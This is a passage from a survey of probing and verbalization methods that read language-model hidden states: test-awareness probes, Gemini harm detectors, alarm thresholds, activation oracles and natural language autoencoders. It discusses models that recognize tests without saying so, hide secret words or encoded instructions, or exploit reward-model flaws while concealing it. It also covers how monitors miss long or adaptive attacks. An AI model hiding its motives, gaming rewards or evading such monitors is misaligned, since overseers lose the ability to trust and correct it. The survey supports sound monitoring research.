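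The same contrast direction could nevertheless change the model's behaviour. Adding it to the hidden states of six layers raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on WildChat from 14.8% to 0.9%. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a probe along the same direction can predict what the model will do without steering.

The symbol gives researchers a label for each prompt, which exposes errors that other labels would hide. If they had labelled prompts by source, every WildChat message would have counted as ordinary use, although the model marked 14.8% of them as tests, and every HarmBench prompt as a test, although the model marked only 5.0% of them that way. A probe that correctly predicted the model's view would have looked wrong wherever the two labels differed.

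The symbol is still an imperfect label. When told outright that it was being evaluated, the model added the symbol to only 70.8% of its replies on EvalAwareBench and hardly ever did so on tasks where it acts as an agent. It may sometimes recognize a test without marking it, and such label errors make any probe look worse than it is. The training may also have shifted the hidden states away from those on which the researchers fitted the probes. But Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case in several respects, since the model relies on conspicuous cues and its awareness isn't entirely hidden.

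## Since 2024: probes as detectors in deployed models

Researchers built most of the probes described so far to learn about a network. A probe can also serve as an alarm in a deployed model, for example to flag requests for help with a cyberattack. Its usefulness then depends on how many cases it misses, how many false alarms it raises and how much it costs to run, and much less on whether the model uses the information the probe reads. The probe can even rely on a property that is merely correlated with the one it should detect, provided that the correlation also holds in the traffic it monitors.

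Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed such detectors for Google's language model. They say their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation, which can double the computation if the second model is as large as the first. A probe adds far less because it uses hidden states the first model already computes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one of its probes needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly a millionth of the 16 billion that a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters needs.

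### Turning many scores into one verdict

A probe produces a score for every token in a conversation, so the detector has to combine these scores. Let $h_1,\dots,h_n$ be the hidden states of the $n$ tokens at one layer and $s_j = w\cdot h_j$ the linear probe's score at position $j$. The detector raises an alarm if the combined score is above a threshold.

| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ |
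| Moving average | the largest $m_j$, where $m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)\,m_{j-1}$ and $m_0 = 0$ |
| Attention | $\sum_j a_j\,(v\cdot h_j)$, where $a_j = \exp(q\cdot h_j)\,/\sum_k \exp(q\cdot h_k)$ |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ |
| Maximum over rolling windows | $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{i+t}$ |

The attention probe learns a vector $v$ that gives each position a score and a vector $q$ that determines how much that position counts. The last method averages the scores in every stretch of $T$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

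For example, suppose a probe scores alarming tokens 4 and all others −1, and the threshold is 0. The moving average uses $\alpha = 0.5$, the windows are 10 tokens long, and the attention probe gives alarming tokens 20 times the weight of others. The table compares a short attack, a long attack and a harmless text in which the probe wrongly scores a single word as alarming.

| Method | 10 alarming tokens in a row out of 20 | 10 alarming tokens in a row out of 1,000 | 1 stray token out of 1,000 |
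|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.50 | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| Moving average | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| Attention | 3.76 | −0.16 | −0.90 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rolling windows | 4 | 4 | −0.5 |

All five methods detect the short attack, but the mean and the attention probe miss the long one. The mean is above zero only if alarming tokens make up more than a fifth of the text. The attention probe tolerates more dilution, but with these weights it would miss the same ten tokens in any text of 810 tokens or more. Larger weights would help, but training only on short texts does little to produce them.

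The maximum catches both attacks but also raises a false alarm over the stray word, and so does the moving average, in which the latest token counts for half. Only the rolling windows classify all three texts correctly, but they would miss an attack with only one or two alarming tokens.

### Short training prompts and long attacks

Real prompts can be far longer than those in the example. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and the hidden states for such prompts take up so much memory that including them made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long. They then tested whether the probes could find a harmful request in a very long prompt of mostly ordinary code.

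For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. All but the two linear probes passed each hidden state through a small nonlinear network before scoring it. The design they selected for further experiments computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the maximum over the windows. For comparison, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each prompt. The table gives error rates in percent.

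| Detector | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Maximum over positions | 15.31 | 0.4 | 7.76 | 5.35 |
| Rolling windows with attention (selected) | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 2.64 |
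| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

The results follow the same pattern as the worked example. The mean and the attention probe do reasonably well on short attacks but miss most of the long ones. The maximum and the moving average find nearly all the long attacks, but they have many more chances to raise false alarms on long harmless prompts. The selected probe avoids both problems and does almost as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, which takes a lot of compute.

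The weighted test error combines these figures with results on other kinds of prompt. False alarms on ordinary traffic count most, because attacks are rare and Google wants to avoid blocking ordinary users. Kramár and colleagues say that such a false alarm counts 10 times as much as a missed attack, but the errors they report fit a ratio of 25 better. With the stated ratio, the selected probe's error would be about 4.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's about 3.1%, so Flash would still have the lower error.

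The paper also reports an error of 2.50% for one variant of the rolling-window probe, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. These results don't support the paper's statement that this variant outperforms all the language models tested. It is still impressive that the probe comes this close to a large language model at a tiny fraction of the cost.

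The selected probe is worse than Flash at detecting attacks in which the harmful intent emerges over several turns. It missed 26.25% of them, while Flash missed 13.51%. The training data included only 41 such conversations, so adding more might help. Attackers who adapt to the detector still often succeed, whether the detector is a probe or a language model.

### High-stakes conversations

The best way to combine scores depends on how the evidence is spread through the text. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's reply could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. They used conversations written by GPT-4o for training and six other collections for testing, including medical notes and messages about mental health.

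Attention, the mean, and a version that weights each token by its own score all worked well here. The maximum and the rolling windows were less consistent, and the last token alone did poorly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. Their texts also had at most 4,000 tokens, so dilution was a much smaller problem than in Gemini's longest prompts.

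The average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters acting as classifiers. But at a threshold that gave 1% false alarms, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model detected 55%, so neither would be good enough to block users automatically.

Training the probe on as few as 32 extra labelled conversations from the setting where it would be used improved it noticeably. With more of these conversations, it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B itself, prompted as a classifier. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the same extra examples to the language models they had trained as classifiers, so those models might have improved just as much.

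Single words caused some of the probe's errors. It flagged a message about picking up a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not the same message without the word "emergency". GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test conversations, so the probe may partly have learned how GPT-4o labels high stakes. This is less of a concern because human annotators mostly agreed with the labels in a sample.

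### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A cheap detector doesn't have to decide every case. In a cascade, the probe handles the clear cases and a language model reads the rest. With two thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$ for the probe's score $s$, the rule is

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases}\text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1,\\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2,\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2.\end{cases}$$

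Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to the language model, which takes more compute. If the language model reads 8% of the prompts, the cascade uses about 8% of the compute needed for it to read them all, since the probe's own compute is negligible.

Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash could have a lower error than either alone, while using Flash on fewer than a tenth of the prompts. This is possible because the two detectors make different mistakes. The margins of error mostly overlap, though, so the evidence is much stronger for the cost saving than for the gain in accuracy.

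McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then averaged its scores with the probe's. Sending 40% of the conversations to an 8-billion-parameter classifier worked as well as sending it all of them. Combining the probe with Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest classifier, saved computation but didn't improve on Llama's best performance.

Choosing cases near the median works for their test sets because half the conversations are high-stakes, which puts the median near the border between the two groups. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary conversations, and the language model would process cases that weren't in doubt. The two thresholds avoid this problem because they can be set anywhere on the scale.

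### When a high AUROC isn't enough

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases overall, but an alarm uses a single threshold. Suppose 6% of harmless cases score higher than every harmful one, and the other 94% score lower than every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.94, yet any threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless cases misses every harmful one.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether a probe could predict that an AI agent would follow a malicious instruction hidden in the data it was reading. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. Gao treats this result as inconclusive because he had decided in advance that he needed at least 40 such cases. On the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues,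 a detector that used both hidden states and the text had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of cases at a threshold chosen for the same false alarm rate.

False alarms also add up when a task gives the detector several chances to misfire. If each of ten harmless attempts has an independent 5% chance of setting off the alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

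A detector that looks acceptable for single replies could therefore interrupt 40% of harmless tasks.

Setting the threshold reliably also takes data. With $m$ harmless examples, the strictest threshold one can justify is the highest score among them. If more than 5% of all harmless cases scored above that value, the chance of seeing none of them in the sample would be less than $0.95^m$. This bound falls below 5% when $m \ge 59$, so it takes at least 59 examples to establish a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. In another of Gao's tests, only 23 independent harmless cases were available, too few to establish even a 10% rate with the same confidence.

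### Training on a handful of examples

Harmless examples are usually plentiful, but developers may have only a few confirmed examples of the behaviour a detector should catch. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives available. When they used all the negatives, they gave the positives more weight in the linear probes.

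They tested this on spam emails, with 1,750 negatives, and on dishonest answers, with 340. For the five best probes, using all the negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of positives caught rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on dishonesty. This may be because the extra negatives cover more of the variation among harmless hidden states, so the probe is less likely to rely on an accidental feature of a few examples. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC hardly improved.

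Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Making 10 or 20 times as many was less useful, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the synthetic emails. Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positives.

These results are encouraging, but spam is easy for a modern language model to detect. On text-message spam, using all the negatives raised the email probes' AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points. The few known examples of a rare behaviour are unlikely to cover all the forms it could take, so this kind of distribution shift is a serious concern.

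### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct each hidden state from a few active features, out of the thousands or even millions it has learned. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable concept, such as living rooms or Italy. A probe that reads these features instead of the raw hidden state might then need less data and be less easily misled.

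Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes, and compared them with five standard methods applied directly to the hidden states. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data. Adding autoencoder probes to the options did not improve the final result on average, even when training data were scarce or one class was rare. Autoencoder probes also did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

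A feature that works well as a detector can fail when the data distribution shifts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences. It apparently responded to the English words more than to the idea of a living room.

How the probes combined token positions also affected this comparison. When every probe read only the last token, autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. In a test on 60 datasets, autoencoder probes that could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text won 19.6% of the time against ordinary probes still restricted to the last token. That share fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues added an ordinary probe that used attention over all positions.

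Features can still help people spot flaws in a dataset. One feature that helped distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's responded mainly to punctuation. It was useful because ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop. The researchers could also find this flaw with an ordinary probe, by checking which tokens in other texts it scored highest.

### Cheap reading or special access

A probe that reads hidden states might detect things that the text doesn't reveal. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for sabotage and deception beat every text monitor given only the model's actions, at a fraction of the cost, though false alarms may be a problem in practice. But a text monitor may do worse because it interprets the text poorly, even when the text contains the information.

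Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*. They trained detectors to predict whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer to a moral question, or whether an instruction hidden in a code submission had made the model accept the submission. Some detectors used the hidden states from the original run. Others used those from the same model when it processed the conversation again with a paraphrased prompt, different formatting or an added introduction. The detectors were extra weights that could use all the model's layers, so they were more powerful than ordinary probes.

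The original hidden states gave the best results in every setting, but their AUROC was at most 0.014 higher than that of the strongest alternative. The advantage was larger for examples where paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that the original run contains some information that a second reading loses. For most cases in these two tasks, though, the same model could recover nearly all the useful information by reading the conversation again. The main advantage of using the original hidden states is therefore that it doesn't require another run of the model.

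## Since 2024: describing a hidden state in words

An ordinary probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. A probe trained to detect lies can't reveal that a model has mistaken its user for a Russian speaker, and nobody would train a probe for that mistake without already suspecting it. Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to answer arbitrary questions about hidden states, or to describe them without being asked a question. This is still auxiliary prediction, but the target is text instead of a category or a number.

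The second model is also far more powerful than an ordinary probe. It can write a plausible description of almost anything, so the old worry about probes that learn the task themselves becomes more serious.

### Reading hidden states with the output layer

Two earlier methods turn hidden states into words without any human labels. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020. A transformer's output layer converts the last hidden state $h_L$ into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same output layer to the hidden state at an earlier layer $\ell$:

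$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $W_U$ holds the output layer's weights and $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the rescaling step that comes before it. If $u_k$ is the update that layer $k$ adds, then

$$h_L = h_\ell + u_{\ell+1} + \dots + u_L,$$

and the lens gives the prediction that the network would make if it skipped the remaining updates.

The logit lens can fail if an earlier layer stores information in a form that the output layer can't read. Belrose and colleagues addressed this in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) by training one affine map (a matrix and a constant vector) for each layer:

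$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the network's final prediction and the lens's prediction,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_L)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big].$$

The network's own predictions serve as labels, so any text can be training data.

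For example, suppose the vocabulary contains only "Paris" and "Rome", there is no rescaling, and the output layer takes the first entry of the hidden state as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "Rome". A final state of $(2,0)$ gives "Paris" a probability of 0.88. If an earlier layer stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, as $(0,2)$, the logit lens gives "Rome" a probability of 0.88. A tuned lens with

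$$A_\ell = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad b_\ell = (0,0)$$

swaps them back and gives the right answer. But the tuned lens is a trained probe, so a good match doesn't prove that the network had settled on "Paris" by layer $\ell$. The matrix may have learned a step that the later layers carry out.

Both lenses produce probabilities for single tokens. They can't express a thought such as "the user is probably a beginner".

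### Training a model to answer questions

In 2024, two methods called SelfIE and Patchscopes inserted a hidden state into a copy of the language model and prompted the copy to interpret it. They involve no training, and they are often brittle because the copy expects word vectors and receives something quite different. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained the copy for the job. Their method works like this:

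1. Put an instruction before an ordinary question, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?"
2. Run this prompt through the target model and store hidden states from a middle layer.
3. Have another language model write a question and answer about the reply, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate."
4. Insert the hidden states into the copy, called the decoder, followed by the question, and train it to produce the answer.

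If $H$ is the set of inserted hidden states, $q$ the question and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ the tokens of the answer, training minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid H, q, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

The decoder could answer just by reading the word "pirate" from the hidden states at the instruction, so Pan and colleagues often gave it only the states at the question about the sky. These states still carry information about the instruction, because attention brings it in from the earlier words.

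In the 2026 version of the paper, Pan and colleagues used 16,732 training items, which OpenAI's o1-preview helped write. They tested the decoder on models with hidden instructions to play a famous person or character, none of whom had appeared in the decoder's training. The decoder received hidden states from the user's messages, while GPT-4 received the whole conversation without the instruction. The decoder identified the persona more often than GPT-4 did, by 2.7 percentage points on a mixed list and by 18.7 points on a list of scientists only. The comparison couldn't include linear probes, because training one requires a list of the possible personas.

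This is decent evidence that the decoder extracts something from the hidden states, because the target model was given the instruction and GPT-4 wasn't. The comparison with linear probes is less convincing. Pan and colleagues took hidden states from phrases about a subject such as LeBron James and tested both methods on questions such as which sport he plays. The decoder was 32.2 points more accurate than linear probes on average. But a linear probe has to learn from its labels which athletes play which sport, while the decoder is a copy of Llama-3-8B, which already encodes many facts about athletes. The hidden state only has to identify LeBron James, and the decoder can supply the sport.

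### Facts that the decoder can't know

*PersonaQA*, a test from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), uses invented facts to check whether a decoder gets its answers from the hidden states. Researchers train the target model on biographies of fictional people, then give it a prompt that contains only a name. If the decoder can say what this person likes to eat, it must have got the answer from the hidden states, because neither the prompt nor the decoder's own training data contains it. LatentQA-style decoders did barely better than chance, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

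Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on more varied data and got better results. They used about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about hidden instructions, from Pan and colleagues
- yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the tokens whose hidden states the decoder receives.

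The last kind needs no human labels, so researchers can produce as much of it as they like.

To insert a vector $v$, they add it to the decoder's own hidden state $h$ at a placeholder token, after rescaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The rescaling lets one decoder take vectors of very different sizes, but it discards any information in the norm of $v$. In averaged word vectors, the norm contains much of the information about sentence length.

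On a new version of PersonaQA with 100 fictional people, the accuracy of the three open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with all the training data. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The hidden states may not have contained enough information for much more than 14%, since linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset. The target models themselves answered over 80% of open questions about the fictional people correctly, but did little better than chance when Karvonen and colleagues rephrased the questions as yes-or-no questions.

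The oracles also did well on models that concealed information. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on hidden states, which used the logit lens. In another test, the model followed an encoded instruction that it wouldn't reveal, and the oracle found the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Some methods that used no hidden states were also competitive, such as starting a user message with words like "The secret is" and having the model complete it.

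Tests with invented facts and secrets can show that a decoder's answer didn't come entirely from general knowledge, but not that its answers are reliable elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little information. Barez and colleagues list poor generalization beyond the training data as a weakness of LatentQA.

### Rebuilding a hidden state from its description

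An oracle needs a question, and the question can suggest the answer. If researchers ask whether a model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle might say yes because that sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method, developed at Anthropic, trains two modified copies of the target model:

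1. A "verbalizer" receives a hidden state $h$ in place of a word vector and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
2. A "reconstructor" reads only the description and outputs a vector $\hat h$.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a better reconstruction. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

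$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

which is an $R^2$ for whole vectors, with $\bar h$ as the average hidden state.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. To write them, Opus read the text before each hidden state and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from this starting style. For three Claude models, the score was 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

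### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

A high score rules out generic descriptions. If the text were unrelated to the hidden state, the reconstructor could do no better than output the average hidden state, which scores zero.

The description can still be false. Suppose half the hidden states are $(1,0)$ and come from recipes, and the other half are $(-1,0)$ and come from contracts. If the verbalizer describes every recipe as a poem and every contract as a weather report, the reconstructor can learn to output $(1,0)$ for "poem" and $(-1,0)$ for "weather report". Every reconstruction is then exact, and each state is at distance 1 from the average state, $(0,0)$, so the score is a perfect $1 - 0/1 = 1$ even though every description is wrong.

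Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on meaning rather than exact wording. But this test wouldn't catch the verbalizer in the example, because a French translation of "poem" still means "poem". The initial training on summaries makes such a swap unlikely for the topic of a text, but it protects much less against false claims about what the model is thinking, because the summaries were themselves guesses about that.

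Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a similar objection. They imagine a description that first presents a hidden state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without making the reconstruction worse.

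*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes Chalnev's independent version of the method, whose descriptions picked out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes, however, classified the same hidden states better than Chalnev's decoder did. In Anthropic's experiments, the rate of false claims about the input text stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that claims about general topics were correct about 64% of the time, and claims about specific details, such as quotes, only 24% of the time.

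Deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was noisy. Deleting a false but related claim also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that being near the right topic makes a claim useful to the reconstructor. All of these claims were about the text, so they can be checked against it. Nobody has a comparable measure of accuracy for claims about the model's reasoning.

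Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions can become less useful as reconstruction improves. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tracked scores on several tests over 500 training steps. All scores rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the method behind a mathematical answer and the period in which a book was written. They suggest that details more helpful for reconstruction replaced this information. They also tried rewarding claims that a language model judged to be true. Using this reward briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but using it throughout made them vague.

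One result in the same study favours the method. Qwen3-8B guessed an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age or a book's period better from descriptions of four to eight of its own hidden states than from the text itself. This held for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained the information, but the descriptions made it easier for Qwen to use.

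### Measuring unspoken awareness of tests

Anthropic's best-known use of the method is to look for signs that a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. Researchers also use test-awareness probes for this purpose, but they have to choose the probes' training prompts in advance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and generated a description at each one. They counted a response as aware of being tested if a language model judged that any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. This judge agreed with human graders on 97% of 186 descriptions. The measured rate of awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's own summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% on the coding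 benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% on real conversations.

These percentages depend on the number of tokens. If the verbalizer falsely mentioned a test at one token in a thousand, independently each time, the chance of at least one false mention in a response would be

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049.$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the rule is arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, their measure detected less awareness than was explicit in the model's written output, apparently because the randomly chosen tokens missed the short passages that expressed it.

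Since nobody can observe what the model believes, they checked whether the measure responds to changes that should affect it. The measure was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they added a vector for "being tested" to the hidden states and fell when they subtracted it. They also had Claude rewrite test prompts to look more realistic, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a lab. With the rewritten prompts, the measure stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise.

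Šekrst and Geld reply that a hidden state would pass the same checks if it encoded only that the prompt was artificial or formatted like a benchmark. The check with the added vector is especially weak because that vector came from prompts stating that the model is being tested. The result therefore mainly shows that the verbalizer can describe such a vector after someone adds it.

The verbalizer might also recognize the test itself. On SWE-bench, a description that mentioned the "swebench task format" counted as awareness. But the verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6, which has information about this benchmark, so it could have inferred that the problem came from SWE-bench even if the hidden state represented only a bug in a particular piece of software. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that this is less of a risk than with a model that reads the whole conversation, because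 the verbalizer receives only one hidden state. A stricter test would apply the method to a model like the one Donnelly and colleagues trained to mark the tests it recognizes, since this provides a label for each prompt.

### Editing a description to change the output

A description can also serve as the starting point for an intervention. Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the words related to the rabbit rhyme to fit a mouse, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference $\Delta = \hat h_{\text{edited}} - \hat h_{\text{original}}$ to the real hidden state:

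$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. Replacing the hidden state with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

This shows that the direction from the reconstructor affects the output. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because adding a vector for "mouse" could produce a mouse regardless of what the model had planned.

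Another experiment avoids part of this problem. Opus's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd one. Opus usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Opus gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer, so it must have worked through some computation about rewards. Šekrst and Geld argue that the state could still be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about what will be rewarded. Small changes to the prompt also altered the model's behaviour, and the result appeared not to replicate on the public version of the model.

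### Finding a hidden motive

Descriptions are most useful when researchers can check them in some other way. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the reply began, often before anything in the message suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples.

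Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a more systematic test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had learned from invented documents about an Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. Further training taught it to exploit these flaws, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent had to discover why the model behaved this way. Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders.

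The gain has limits. An autoencoder trained on a later layer produced no mention of reward models. When the agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, the search worked well by itself and the autoencoder didn't help.

The crucial information also may not have come from the hidden states. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its weights already encoded the Oxford study. It might have detected chocolate in a recipe and recalled the study by itself. The result therefore doesn't show that the model was representing the study while it wrote the recipe, though this may not matter to an auditor, since the knowledge came from the suspect model either way. A better test would use a verbalizer made from the model before it read the documents. This should be feasible, because Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation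 Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an autoencoder often works on lightly retrained versions of its original model, with a noticeable loss of reconstruction quality only for the largest model they tested.

The verbalizer also takes far more computation than a linear probe. It generates about 500 tokens for every hidden state, while a probe computes only a weighted sum. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

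### Comparing a probe with the model's own report

Researchers can get a description more simply by asking the model about its own hidden states. They can test its answers by changing a hidden state themselves, so that they know the right answer. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compared such answers with a linear probe's readings.

They gave OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers publish versions from every stage of training, a list of nine short sentences. While the model processed the list, they added a vector to the hidden states of every word in one sentence $k$:

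$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, r\,\hat v \quad\text{for every token } t \text{ in sentence } k.$$

Here $\hat v$ has length one, $r$ is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, and $\alpha$ was 4 in the main experiment. The model was then asked which sentence had been altered, and its answer was the digit from 1 to 9 to which it gave the highest probability. The probe was a logistic regression that predicted the altered sentence from the layer 24 hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The table gives accuracies in percent, where guessing would score 11.1.

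| Version of the model | Layer where the vector was added | Linear probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 0 | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Finished base model | 0 | 99.1 | 89.6 |
| Finished base model | 6 | 83.1 | 37.7 |

Early in training, the probe could read the location almost perfectly while the model's answers were no better than guesses. The model may not have learned to answer questions yet. The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples while the model received none. The last row shows that a finished model can still fail to report information that a probe can read, and that its success depends heavily on where researchers add the vector.

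Even before the network had any training, the probe was 37.2% accurate, compared with 11.3% for a control with shuffled labels. In other networks with random weights, a probe could find the altered sentence more often than chance after 256 further tokens, even with no question in the prompt. Attention carries traces of the change to later positions even in untrained networks.

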